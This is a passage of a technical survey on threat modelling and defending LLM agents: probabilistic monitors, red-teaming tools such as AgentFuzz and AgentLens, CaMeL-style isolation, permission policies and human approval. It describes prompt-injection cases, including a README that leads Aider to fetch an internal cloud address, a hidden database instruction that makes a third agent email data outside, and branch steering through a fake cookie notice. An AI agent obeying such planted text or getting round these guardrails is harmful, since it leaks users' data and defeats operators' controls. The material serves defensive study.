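Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, order paths without estimating any probabilities. Their auditing tool adds up the severity of the weaknesses on a path, $V$, and counts its length, $\text{Len}$. It divides each by the largest value on the list and combines them:

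$$\text{Priority} = 0.7\,\hat{V} - 0.3\,\widehat{\text{Len}}$$

Length lowers a path's score because each extra component is another place where the attack can fail. Suppose the direct route from the invoice to the outgoing email has a severity of 8 and a length of 3, and the route through a saved note has a severity of 10 and a length of 5. The direct route scores 0.38 and the other scores 0.40. Such a small difference means little, since Lv and colleagues chose the weights by experience. They also tested every path on their lists, so the study doesn't show whether the score ranks the real ones first.

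Measuring success rates wouldn't easily settle a close ranking either. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which compares ways for agents to recover from failures, estimates that certifying which of several actions is best would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each if their success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. It is more realistic to sort paths into a few broad groups, by severity first, and test every path in the worst group.

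### Learning the probabilities from traces

A team can estimate the probabilities by counting moves in its traces instead of guessing them. If the assistant queried the customer database after 30 of the 100 emails it read, the estimate for that move is 0.3. The result is a Markov chain, a graph of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Software can then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state, a technique that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls probabilistic model checking.

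Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever reaching the bad state from state $s$. It is 1 in the bad state itself and 0 once the task has ended safely. For every other state,

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'}$$

With the invented figures, the equation gives 0.02 again, but it also handles loops. Suppose that once the assistant has the customer list, it sends the list with probability 0.4, stops with probability 0.3, and makes some other call and returns to the same state with probability 0.3. The chance $x$ of a leak from this state then satisfies $x = 0.4 + 0.3x$, which gives 0.57 instead of 0.4. The chance of a leak for each email rises from 0.020 to 0.029.

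ProbGuard, which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), uses a chain like this to monitor robots and self-driving cars. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs of each household task and counted the moves between states. In one chain, 31 of the 184 moves recorded from a stove-off state led to a stove-on state, a probability of about 17%.

During a live run, ProbGuard works out the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold, it either stops the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt. The household robot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, produced these results:

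| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour, but the robot then finished only about one task in ten. Warning the model prevented more unsafe behaviour than stopping at the looser threshold, and the robot finished more tasks.

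In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but it also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

The experiments show that a rough chain can be useful, but 30 traces are too few for a guarantee. For the household tasks, the researchers calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 0.10 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces. That margin is far too wide for a path whose probability is 0.02. The guarantee also assumes that the states capture everything that affects the next move. If a hostile email read ten steps ago still affects the agent's choices but no state records it, more traces won't correct the error.

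*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent works. Developers define the states and actions by hand, and the program logs each move. A background process updates the probabilities and passes them to Storm, a model checker, which computes quantities such as the chance of success and the expected number of steps to completion. Developers can set thresholds that trigger an alert or an automatic response.

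AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain outcomes. For example, an agent can choose to run tests but not whether they pass. Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. After forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't measure how accurate its predictions are or whether they prevent failures.

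The agent's usual behaviour, such as that 75%, is a poor guide to what it would do under attack. A more cautious measure, which a decision process lets us calculate, is the highest probability of harm over all the choices the agent could make. For the finance assistant without controls, that probability is 1, as the four-state model implied. If one approval is required, the highest probability of harm is the chance that the employee approves a bad request.

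### When two checks fail together

Multiplying probabilities can also make a set of defences look stronger than it is. Suppose the company installs two filters that each miss 5% of hostile emails. If their mistakes are independent, only one hostile email in 400 gets past both, but if they miss the same emails, one in 20 does.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, warn that assuming errors are independent can severely underestimate risk when an agent chains tools together. Their monitor computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the bound holds however the errors are related. In their example, a classifier gives one message a 0.45 chance of mentioning a sensitive company and another a 0.25 chance. A program that checks each message against a threshold of 0.50 would let both through. But the chance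 that at least one is sensitive is 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70.

The limit depends on the strong assumption that attackers can't affect how often the classifiers fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues justify it for tools that receive only trusted input or that resist manipulation, and leave further checks to future work. A filter that reads strangers' emails would have to resist manipulation, and a determined attacker will try to make it fail.

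### Testing paths by running the agent

Reading the code can suggest an attack path, but it can't show that the agent will follow it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that examines an agent's code and configuration files without running anything. On the paper's own benchmark of 22 samples, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. A scan takes about a second, so developers can repeat it after every change. However, the scanner traces data only within a single function, and it can't determine whether the model would ever call the function or whether a guardrail would stop it.

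*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which tests suspicious code in an agent to find places where text from a prompt reaches a dangerous operation, such as one that executes code. It writes a natural-language request using the names of functions on the way to the operation, runs the agent, and measures how close the request came to the operation. It then changes the task or the arguments and tries again. Once a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless command, such as one that prints the number 1, and checks whether the command gets there too.

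Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with 828 such operations. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and all of them were real. Because a model that runs a harmless command might still refuse a harmful one, they also tried real attacks. All 34 succeeded, but 14 needed extra text to overcome the model's resistance and 5 had to escape a restricted environment.

Liu and colleagues also estimated what AgentFuzz had missed by inspecting 83 randomly chosen operations that it had cleared. One was vulnerable. The attack stored its text in one message and took effect only in a second, while AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time. They conclude that few flaws escape the tool. But one in 83 implies about 10 missed flaws among all the operations it cleared, and with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be over 40, which is more than AgentFuzz found.

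### AgentLens

AgentLens is built for attacks that take several steps. It works as follows:

1. It reads the agent's code and configuration and draws a graph. The nodes are components such as tools, memory and calls to the language model, and the arrows show which component calls another or passes data to it.
2. It marks weaknesses on the nodes. Some come from public reports about similar components, and others from a scan of the code by Anthropic's Claude Code.
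3. It adds guardrails to the graph, such as permission checks and human approvals, with the rule that each one enforces.
4. It follows the arrows from every place where outside text can enter to every operation that could do damage. It drops any path contained in a longer one, and keeps one path from each group with the same start, end and weaknesses.
5. A language model writes an attack for each path, disguised as ordinary work and designed to get past the guardrails.
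6. The model spreads the attack over a conversation of up to five turns, so that the agent reaches the dangerous operation in the course of a plausible task.
7. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks whether a violation really happened. Security experts then review the findings.

Lv and colleagues applied it to five popular coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.6. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average.

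| Agent | Paths proposed | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 44 |

That is an average of 14 paths per agent, of which 62.86% led to a confirmed vulnerability. Twelve of the findings are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

One of these involved Aider, which can fetch web pages but didn't check whether an address belonged to an internal service. The testers put the address of a cloud provider's internal information service in a project's README file and presented it as documentation. In the first turn, they asked Aider to read the file. In the second, they asked it to write a function that used the address and to fetch the address as a connection test. Aider asked for confirmation but didn't check the destination, and then sent the request.

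The flaw is real, but the testers controlled both the file and the user's side of the conversation. An outside attacker could write the README but would need a developer to request the fetch and confirm it. Successful tests of this kind show that nothing in the software stops the attack, but not how often an outsider could succeed.

The researchers also compared the three tools on Langflow, a program for building agents, and on Aider:

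| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit scored zero on Langflow, compared with 40 out of 42 on its own benchmark. Its errors included reporting dummy passwords in test files as real ones. AgentFuzz wrote 30 starting prompts for Aider, and none reached a dangerous operation. AgentLens leads partly because its scope is wider, since AgentFuzz looks for only one family of flaws and leaves attacks that need several interactions to future work.

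### How many real paths a tool finds

The 62.86% figure measures precision, the share of AgentLens's proposed paths that were real, so it doesn't show how many real paths the tool missed. AgentLens found 8 exploitable paths in Aider, and the percentage would be the same whether Aider had 8 such paths or 80. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered in the five agents.

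To measure recall, the researchers collected 20 known vulnerabilities in a version of OpenClaw, and AgentLens found 15 of them. The language model may have seen public reports of these flaws in its training. But when it did the same job without AgentLens, it found none in one run and two in each of two others, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The test covered only known flaws that the researchers could reproduce, and undiscovered flaws may well be harder to find.

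The number of confirmed vulnerabilities can also change when the tests are repeated. The researchers kept the graph for Aider fixed and generated new attacks and conversations five times. Four runs confirmed 7 vulnerabilities and one confirmed 8. A team that ran the tests once would probably have missed at least one flaw, even though the relevant attack path was already on its list.

### What a failed test shows

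One successful attack proves that a path exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the path is safe. A guardrail may have blocked the attack, or there may be no input that can reach the operation. The attack may also have been poorly worded, or the model may have taken a different step that it won't take next time. The 26 paths that AgentLens proposed but didn't confirm may therefore still be exploitable.

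With the invented figures, ten test emails would all fail 82% of the time, although the path is open. To work out how many tests are enough, suppose the true success rate is $\varepsilon$ and the tests are independent. The chance that all $N$ of them fail is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. A team that wants this chance to be at most $\delta$ needs

$$N \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Success rate to rule out | Failed attacks needed, 95% confidence | Failed attacks needed, 99% confidence |
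|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If all test runs are clean, dividing 3 by the number of runs estimates the highest failure rate they can't exclude at 95% confidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to ten clean runs and finds that they can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. A very unreliable agent can therefore look the same as a perfect one after ten runs, although this doesn't mean that the next run is likely to fail. A lower confidence level requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean runs rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence.

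Published test suites are often too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts. A well-known suite of 313 prompts would miss that failure 73% of the time. The largest suite the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, fewer than the 2,995 in the table.

If an attack succeeds during the tests, the company should normally fix the path before counting more tests. If it only wants to show that the attack's success rate is below 2%, one success raises the required number of tests from 149 to 236.

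The tolerable success rate depends on how many attempts the company expects. If testing rules out a rate of 2%, the true rate could still be just under 2%, and 50 independent emails at that rate would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. To keep the risk from 50 emails below 5%, the rate for each one must be no more than about 0.1%, and establishing that takes around 2,900 test attacks with no successes. Attackers may make far more than 50 attempts. In one public competition that NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

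All these numbers are minimums, because test runs are rarely independent. Sending the same email 149 times measures how the model responds to that email, but provides little evidence about other wordings. A better test varies the wording, the email's position in the inbox and the task the employee has set, and lets testers learn from their failures. But once testers adapt, the formula no longer strictly applies, and no fixed number of tests can rule out a new attack succeeding.

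Reported zeros also need a description of what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. These counts can't go into the formula as if they were the same kind of trial.

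For routine use, a team can turn the arithmetic into a fixed rule. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't made a system worse. It passes an agent only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above the required level. An agent whose true success rate is below that level can still pass by luck, but the team chooses in advance what chance of this to accept, such as 5%.

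A control that the program enforces needs far fewer test runs. If the program refuses every unapproved `send_email` call in the state "Both", the refusal doesn't depend on how the model responds to an email. A tester can make the forbidden call directly, without persuading the model to make it, and a few runs for each tool and state will show whether the check works.

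## Designing the system so that fewer paths are possible

Once a team has confirmed an attack path, the most reliable fixes change the program so that the path can't occur, whatever the model decides. These designs range from taking every choice away from the model to leaving it free and asking a person to approve the riskiest tool calls. Stricter designs stop more attacks, but they usually also stop the agent from finishing some ordinary tasks.

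### A fixed workflow

A programmer could fix every step of the finance assistant's work in advance. Code would read one email, find the sender in the customer database, give the model the email and that one record, and send the model's draft to the address on file. Each email would have only one possible path. The hostile invoice email couldn't make the model search for other customers, because the model would have no tools, but the email could still affect the wording of the draft.

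For systems like this, NVIDIA recommends tracing the data flows by hand and ordering the steps so that untrusted data never enters a sensitive tool.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results, so hostile text in the results can't influence it.

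The paper describes the drawbacks of restricting an agent's possible paths but doesn't measure them. For an assistant that organises a user's files, developers would spend most of their effort writing the predefined commands, and the assistant would mostly lose the model's ability to search by meaning.

### A plan made before reading untrusted text

A model can write the plan itself if it does so before reading any untrusted data. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

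Google DeepMind's CaMeL turns the plan into a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. As in FIDES, a second model without tools extracts what the program needs from untrusted text, and the answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can't read.
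4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call.

The program can contain branches, so untrusted text may still affect which path the agent takes, but only among the paths the privileged model wrote. This property is called control-flow integrity.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

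CaMeL's security benefit varied a lot between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might still succeed.

They ran CaMeL without the policies in step 4, which can block tasks even when there is no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with policies and no attacks on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, blocked 26, and allowed 22 plans that didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers expect a stronger planning model to produce fewer of these faulty plans.

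Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed happened because CaMeL fixed the plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only after the agent gets a result, and by then CaMeL can't add one.

This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and missing button. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

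Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, which control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the attack added no new step to it. The agent followed that branch, clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

### Separate agents for strangers' text and private data

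The company could instead divide the finance assistant in two, with one agent reading emails and another holding customer records. Dividing the tools doesn't have to make the assistant less useful. When Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, without any added defence, the average completion rate was 71.7%, against 71.0% for a single agent.

But the division protects the data only if messages between the agents can't carry a stranger's instructions. In one experiment, researchers asked a system of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent handled this text safely as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming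 from its user. The third agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the data to the outside address, even though all three agents were using CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction, which must not contain anything derived from a tool's results, and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planner can't read. With this change, no attack succeeded in 949 tests on each of the five models. The change lowered the completion rate on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

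A simpler way to protect the boundary is to restrict what the reading agent can return. *APPA* (2026) does this with temporary copies of an agent, each of which reads the untrusted text and returns an answer in a fixed form. A hijacked copy can still return a false answer that fits the form. The finance assistant's reading agent, for example, might return only a type of question and a customer number. A hostile email could make it return the wrong number, but the form has no field for an instruction to send the customer list.

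### A list of permitted moves

ControlValve lets the agent choose its next step, but only from an approved graph. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes two stages. Before the task starts, a language model writes a graph of the permitted calls and a plain-language rule for each arrow. During the task, the program refuses any move that isn't in the graph, and a language model then judges whether each remaining call obeys its rule. The graph check is exact, but the language model can misjudge a call. If the rules are too loose, they stay that way for the whole task.

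For billing questions, a graph might let the finance assistant read the inbox, query a customer, send an email, and then query the next customer. With the cap of six calls, this reduces the 19,530 possible sequences to 6. The theft is still one of them, because it uses the same three calls as a legitimate reply. Preventing it then depends on the rule for `send_email` and on the model that evaluates that call.

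Restricting an agent's tools can have little effect on its ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 test tasks. When a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 40.2% when untrusted text was marked for the model. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks with the restricted tools and 67.1% without a defence.

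With the paper's own list of permitted tools, the estimated attack success rate was 9.6% and the completion rate was 60.1%. The researchers applied the list to recorded runs and counted every blocked task as a failure, although a live agent might have found another way to finish. Limits on scope and order lowered attack success by only a few more percentage points.

Permissions can also restrict where a tool's arguments come from, which matters when an attack uses permitted tools. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools, argument sources and workflow stages. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, this reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% and lowered task completion by 2.0 points. If a legitimate step needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model can grant it, so the protection also depends on that model's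 judgement.

### A policy check that takes account of earlier steps

A policy check can use the history of the task as well as the call itself. The label checks in FIDES do this by recording what the agent has read. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, extend the idea to budgets, approvals and the chain of agents that led to a call. When agent $i$ hands work to agent $j$, the program combines their policies:

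$$T_{i \to j} = T_i \cap T_j, \qquad B_{i \to j} = \min(B_i, B_j), \qquad H_{i \to j} = H_i \lor H_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of permitted tools, $B$ is the available budget, and $H$ is whether an action needs human approval. The second agent gets only the tools that both agents may use and the smaller of the two budgets. It needs approval if either policy requires it. An agent therefore can't escape a restriction by delegating to a less restricted one. Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining policies never adds authority and adds only the restrictions needed to satisfy both.

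They tested the system on 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke a policy, and compared it with a simpler check of users' roles and permitted tools:

| Result | Roles and permitted tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

The higher figure for unsafe actions includes 121 requests for approval, which a careless reviewer might grant. Another 44 unsafe actions went through unrestricted, mainly because the system had wrong or incomplete information, such as a mislabelled document. The proof assumes this information is correct. The researchers defined "unsafe" as breaking one of their policies, so the test measures how well the system enforces those policies, not whether the policies would stop a real attacker.

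### Human approval for effects that nobody can undo

With human approval, the agent still chooses its own steps, but a person checks a chosen step before it takes effect. NVIDIA suggests requiring approval for all sensitive tools as a last resort, when a fully autonomous system can't clean untrusted data or track where it goes. For the finance assistant, `send_email` and `open_page` most need approval, because nobody can take back what they send.

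How much restricting an agent's paths reduces the work it can complete depends on whether someone is available to approve its requests. In the Flowsh tests, the agent completed far fewer of the tasks that mixed untrusted and private data when nobody could approve them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing under time pressure and fatigue. The paper recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

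It also points out that denying one action may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. If the employee refuses to let the finance assistant email customer data, the assistant might put the data in a page request instead. The refusal should therefore cover sending that data by any route.

Reviewers make better decisions when they can see how the agent arrived at the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence from earlier steps. Adding a summary of the likely consequence was associated with a further reduction, though the size of that effect was very uncertain. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those with only the log. A confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so the paper recommends linking every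 claim to evidence they can inspect.

A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests giving them test proposals that each contain a material error, and blocking these before they take effect. If the reviewers approve most of them, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is under company policy.

### Two rules for the finance assistant

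The simplest rule is to block every email the finance assistant tries to send once its context contains both untrusted text and private data, the state called "Both". This removes all 4,632 sequences in which it sends an email from that state. But 2,992 of the remaining sequences contain a page request made in "Both", which can also leak data. As the attack graph showed, the company has to block both routes.

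The rule also stops the assistant from doing its main job, because replying to a customer with their own account details puts it in "Both". It could still acknowledge the email before looking anyone up, or draft a reply for the employee to send.

A less restrictive rule allows emails from "Both" only to the customer's address on file. The company would replace `send_email` in that state with a tool that takes a customer number and a message, and the program would look up the address itself. Page requests from "Both" would remain blocked. Here is how the rules compare, counting sequences of up to six calls:

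| Restriction | Possible sequences | Sequences with an email sent from "Both" | Can it answer with account details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,530 | 4,632 | Yes |
| Only the permitted moves for billing | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| No emails from "Both" | 14,898 | 0 | No |
| No emails or page requests from "Both" | 11,906 | 0 | No |
| Emails from "Both" only to the address on file, and no page requests | 14,898 | 2,992 | Yes |

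The number of possible sequences is a poor guide to safety. The graph of permitted moves allows only six sequences, but without a rule about recipients, four of them could send the customer list to a stranger. The address rule allows thousands of sequences, but none can email the list to anyone who isn't a customer. Forging a customer's address doesn't help the attacker, because the reply goes to the real customer. Saving a note with a false address doesn't help either.

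Some leaks are still possible. An attacker who is also a customer could hide an instruction to send other customers' records to the attacker's own address on file. To prevent this, the program can start a fresh context for each email, allow only one customer's record in that context, and send the reply only to that customer. Even then, account details could reach someone who has broken into the customer's mailbox or persuaded the company's staff to change the address.

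An attacker can also still influence the text of the message, so the fake payment demand remains possible. *NOMOS* (2026), which tests automatic checks on tool calls, found similar gaps on AgentDojo. Injected instructions diverted payments to payees the user already had. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid it.

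### What is left to model

When the program fixes the path, an ordinary data-flow diagram is accurate again. In the fixed billing workflow, one arrow carries the email and one customer's record to the model, and another carries the draft back. No arrow runs from the model's output to the database query, so the analyst can rule out that route from the diagram alone. The analyst can also apply STRIDE to each element without worrying that the model will reorder the steps. The analyst still has to consider what a hostile email could cause the model to write in the draft.

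CaMeL fixes the path separately for each request, so the company can't draw every plan before it deploys the assistant. However, software can check each plan before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a graph of states and searches it for paths that break rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". If it finds one, it returns that path to the privileged model, which can revise the plan.

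Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on seven unsafe versions of a plan for responding to a security alert. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected a large difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL's checks on individual calls can't easily express.

The size of a plan affects how an analyst can review it. Foerster and colleagues found that AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, which a person could read or draw. Their plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, which are more practical to search with software.

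The analyst needs a decision-path model for any choices the program leaves to the model during the task. With the address rule and one customer's record per context, the model no longer chooses who receives the account details, so the analyst can concentrate on which customer the assistant looks up and what it writes to them.

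## Keeping the threat model current

A threat model describes a system as it was when someone drew the model. Engineers keep changing the system, often without updating the model. Some models are also wrong from the start because whoever drew them misunderstood how the system works.

### Checking diagrams against code

Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006), in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security*, compared data-flow diagrams with the programs they described. One large project at Microsoft had more than 1,400 reviewed diagrams, so the researchers wanted software to do much of the checking. Their method has four steps:

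1. Software lists the functions that each compiled program calls.
2. Rules turn these calls into a second diagram, which shows the system as built. For example, any call to the Windows functions for the Registry, a database of settings, adds a data store called "Registry". For a more detailed diagram, someone has to sort the program's own functions into groups.
3. The software compares the two diagrams. A data flow is convergent if it is in both, divergent if it is only in the code, and absent if it is only in the original diagram.
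4. A person resolves each difference by correcting the diagram, correcting the rules, recording an exception with a reason or, in serious cases, changing the code.

Even the diagram for the game Minesweeper left out the Registry and Game Explorer, the part of Windows that enforced parental controls on games.

For one part of an operating system, the first comparison gave 11 convergent findings, 44 divergent and 30 absent. Most of the mismatches came from grouping the functions without the developers' help. After a one-hour meeting with a developer and a few emails, the researchers could account for every mismatch with small corrections and exceptions. They also learned that one process saved its settings by launching another program, and that this interaction was missing from the threat model. A reviewer would have needed to know about it, although it wasn't a security flaw.

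The threat model for another system, which handled internet domain names, referred to program files that no longer existed. The researchers produced a rough new diagram in a few minutes. One unexpected flow in it led to a function whose documentation discouraged its use for security reasons, and the developers agreed to act.

Three programs are too few to show how common such errors are. The 74 initial mismatches also suggest that a raw comparison is of little use until someone who knows the system interprets it. The way the software handles exceptions is worth copying, though. The software stores each exception with the calls that justified it, and flags the exception as suspicious if a later version makes different calls.

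The same comparison would work for the program around an agent's model, because its connections to tools and databases are in the code. But the steps an agent takes also depend on text and settings that can change while the code stays the same.

### Changes that reopen the model

Any of these changes should send the finance assistant's threat model back for review:

| Change | Example | What to redo |
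|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the language model behind the assistant | Repeat the attack tests |
| New or reworded tool description | The supplier of a currency converter rewrites its description | Read the new text as a possible attack, and test how it affects the other tools |
| New data source | The assistant starts reading messages from a supplier's website | Label the source and trace where its text can go |
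| Wider permission | The database account gains the right to edit records | Recheck every rule that assumed it could only read |
| New kind of memory | The whole department starts sharing one store of notes | Work out which tasks can now start in the state "Untrusted" |

A new model version may leave the graph of possible moves intact, as Cho and colleagues' results suggest, but it makes old measurements unreliable. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five rules to recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models. The rules flagged risky actions, such as payments, that had no earlier approval. They caught 48.4% of successful attacks on one model and 91.7% on another.

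Tool descriptions can change without anyone at the company noticing. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol, warns that current client programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. About half (51.1%) had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description under the same name. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name.

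The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures don't show how often the text that a model reads has changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It followed a set of MCP servers through successive releases and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Rechecking only the servers that have changed most often saves effort but can miss most new changes. Using 89 days of registry history, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, mainly because few servers had any earlier change to rank them by. Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each description and rechecking the server whenever the fingerprint changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole catalogue.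 The study covers the registry's short summaries, but Christian Schneider's fingerprint control applies the same check to full tool definitions. A company with a handful of tools can compare fingerprints every time the program loads them.

Microsoft likewise advises companies to pin every outside tool to a specific version and treat its description as code. But fingerprinting a tool's description doesn't detect changes to its code. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose supplier changes the code on its server weeks after the user approved the tool. If the tool's name and version stay the same, nothing prompts the user to approve it again.

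Knowledge of attacks changes too. In April 2025, Microsoft published a list of the ways agents fail, and after a year of testing real systems it added seven categories. So a company should review its threat model from time to time, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

### Agent-BOM

To update the model, an analyst needs to know what the agent consists of and what it has been doing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, put both in a graph called Agent-BOM. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The graph for a system $S$ is

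$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

where $A$ is the set of agents, $V$ the nodes, $E$ the links between nodes, and $\alpha$ a function that attaches security information to nodes and links.

The nodes form two layers. The fixed layer contains what exists before a task starts: the language model, prompts, tools, add-on skills, code and long-term memory. The running layer contains what happens during a task, with nodes for outside input, the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the results it observes.

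Four kinds of link connect them:

| Kind of link | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | Parts of the fixed layer | The finance assistant loads `send_email` |
| Runtime evolution | Steps in the running layer | An email enters the context, which influences a decision |
| Cross-layer binding | A running step and a fixed part | An action invokes `send_email` or writes to the saved notes |
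| Cross-agent propagation | One agent and another | A reading agent sends a customer number to an answering agent |

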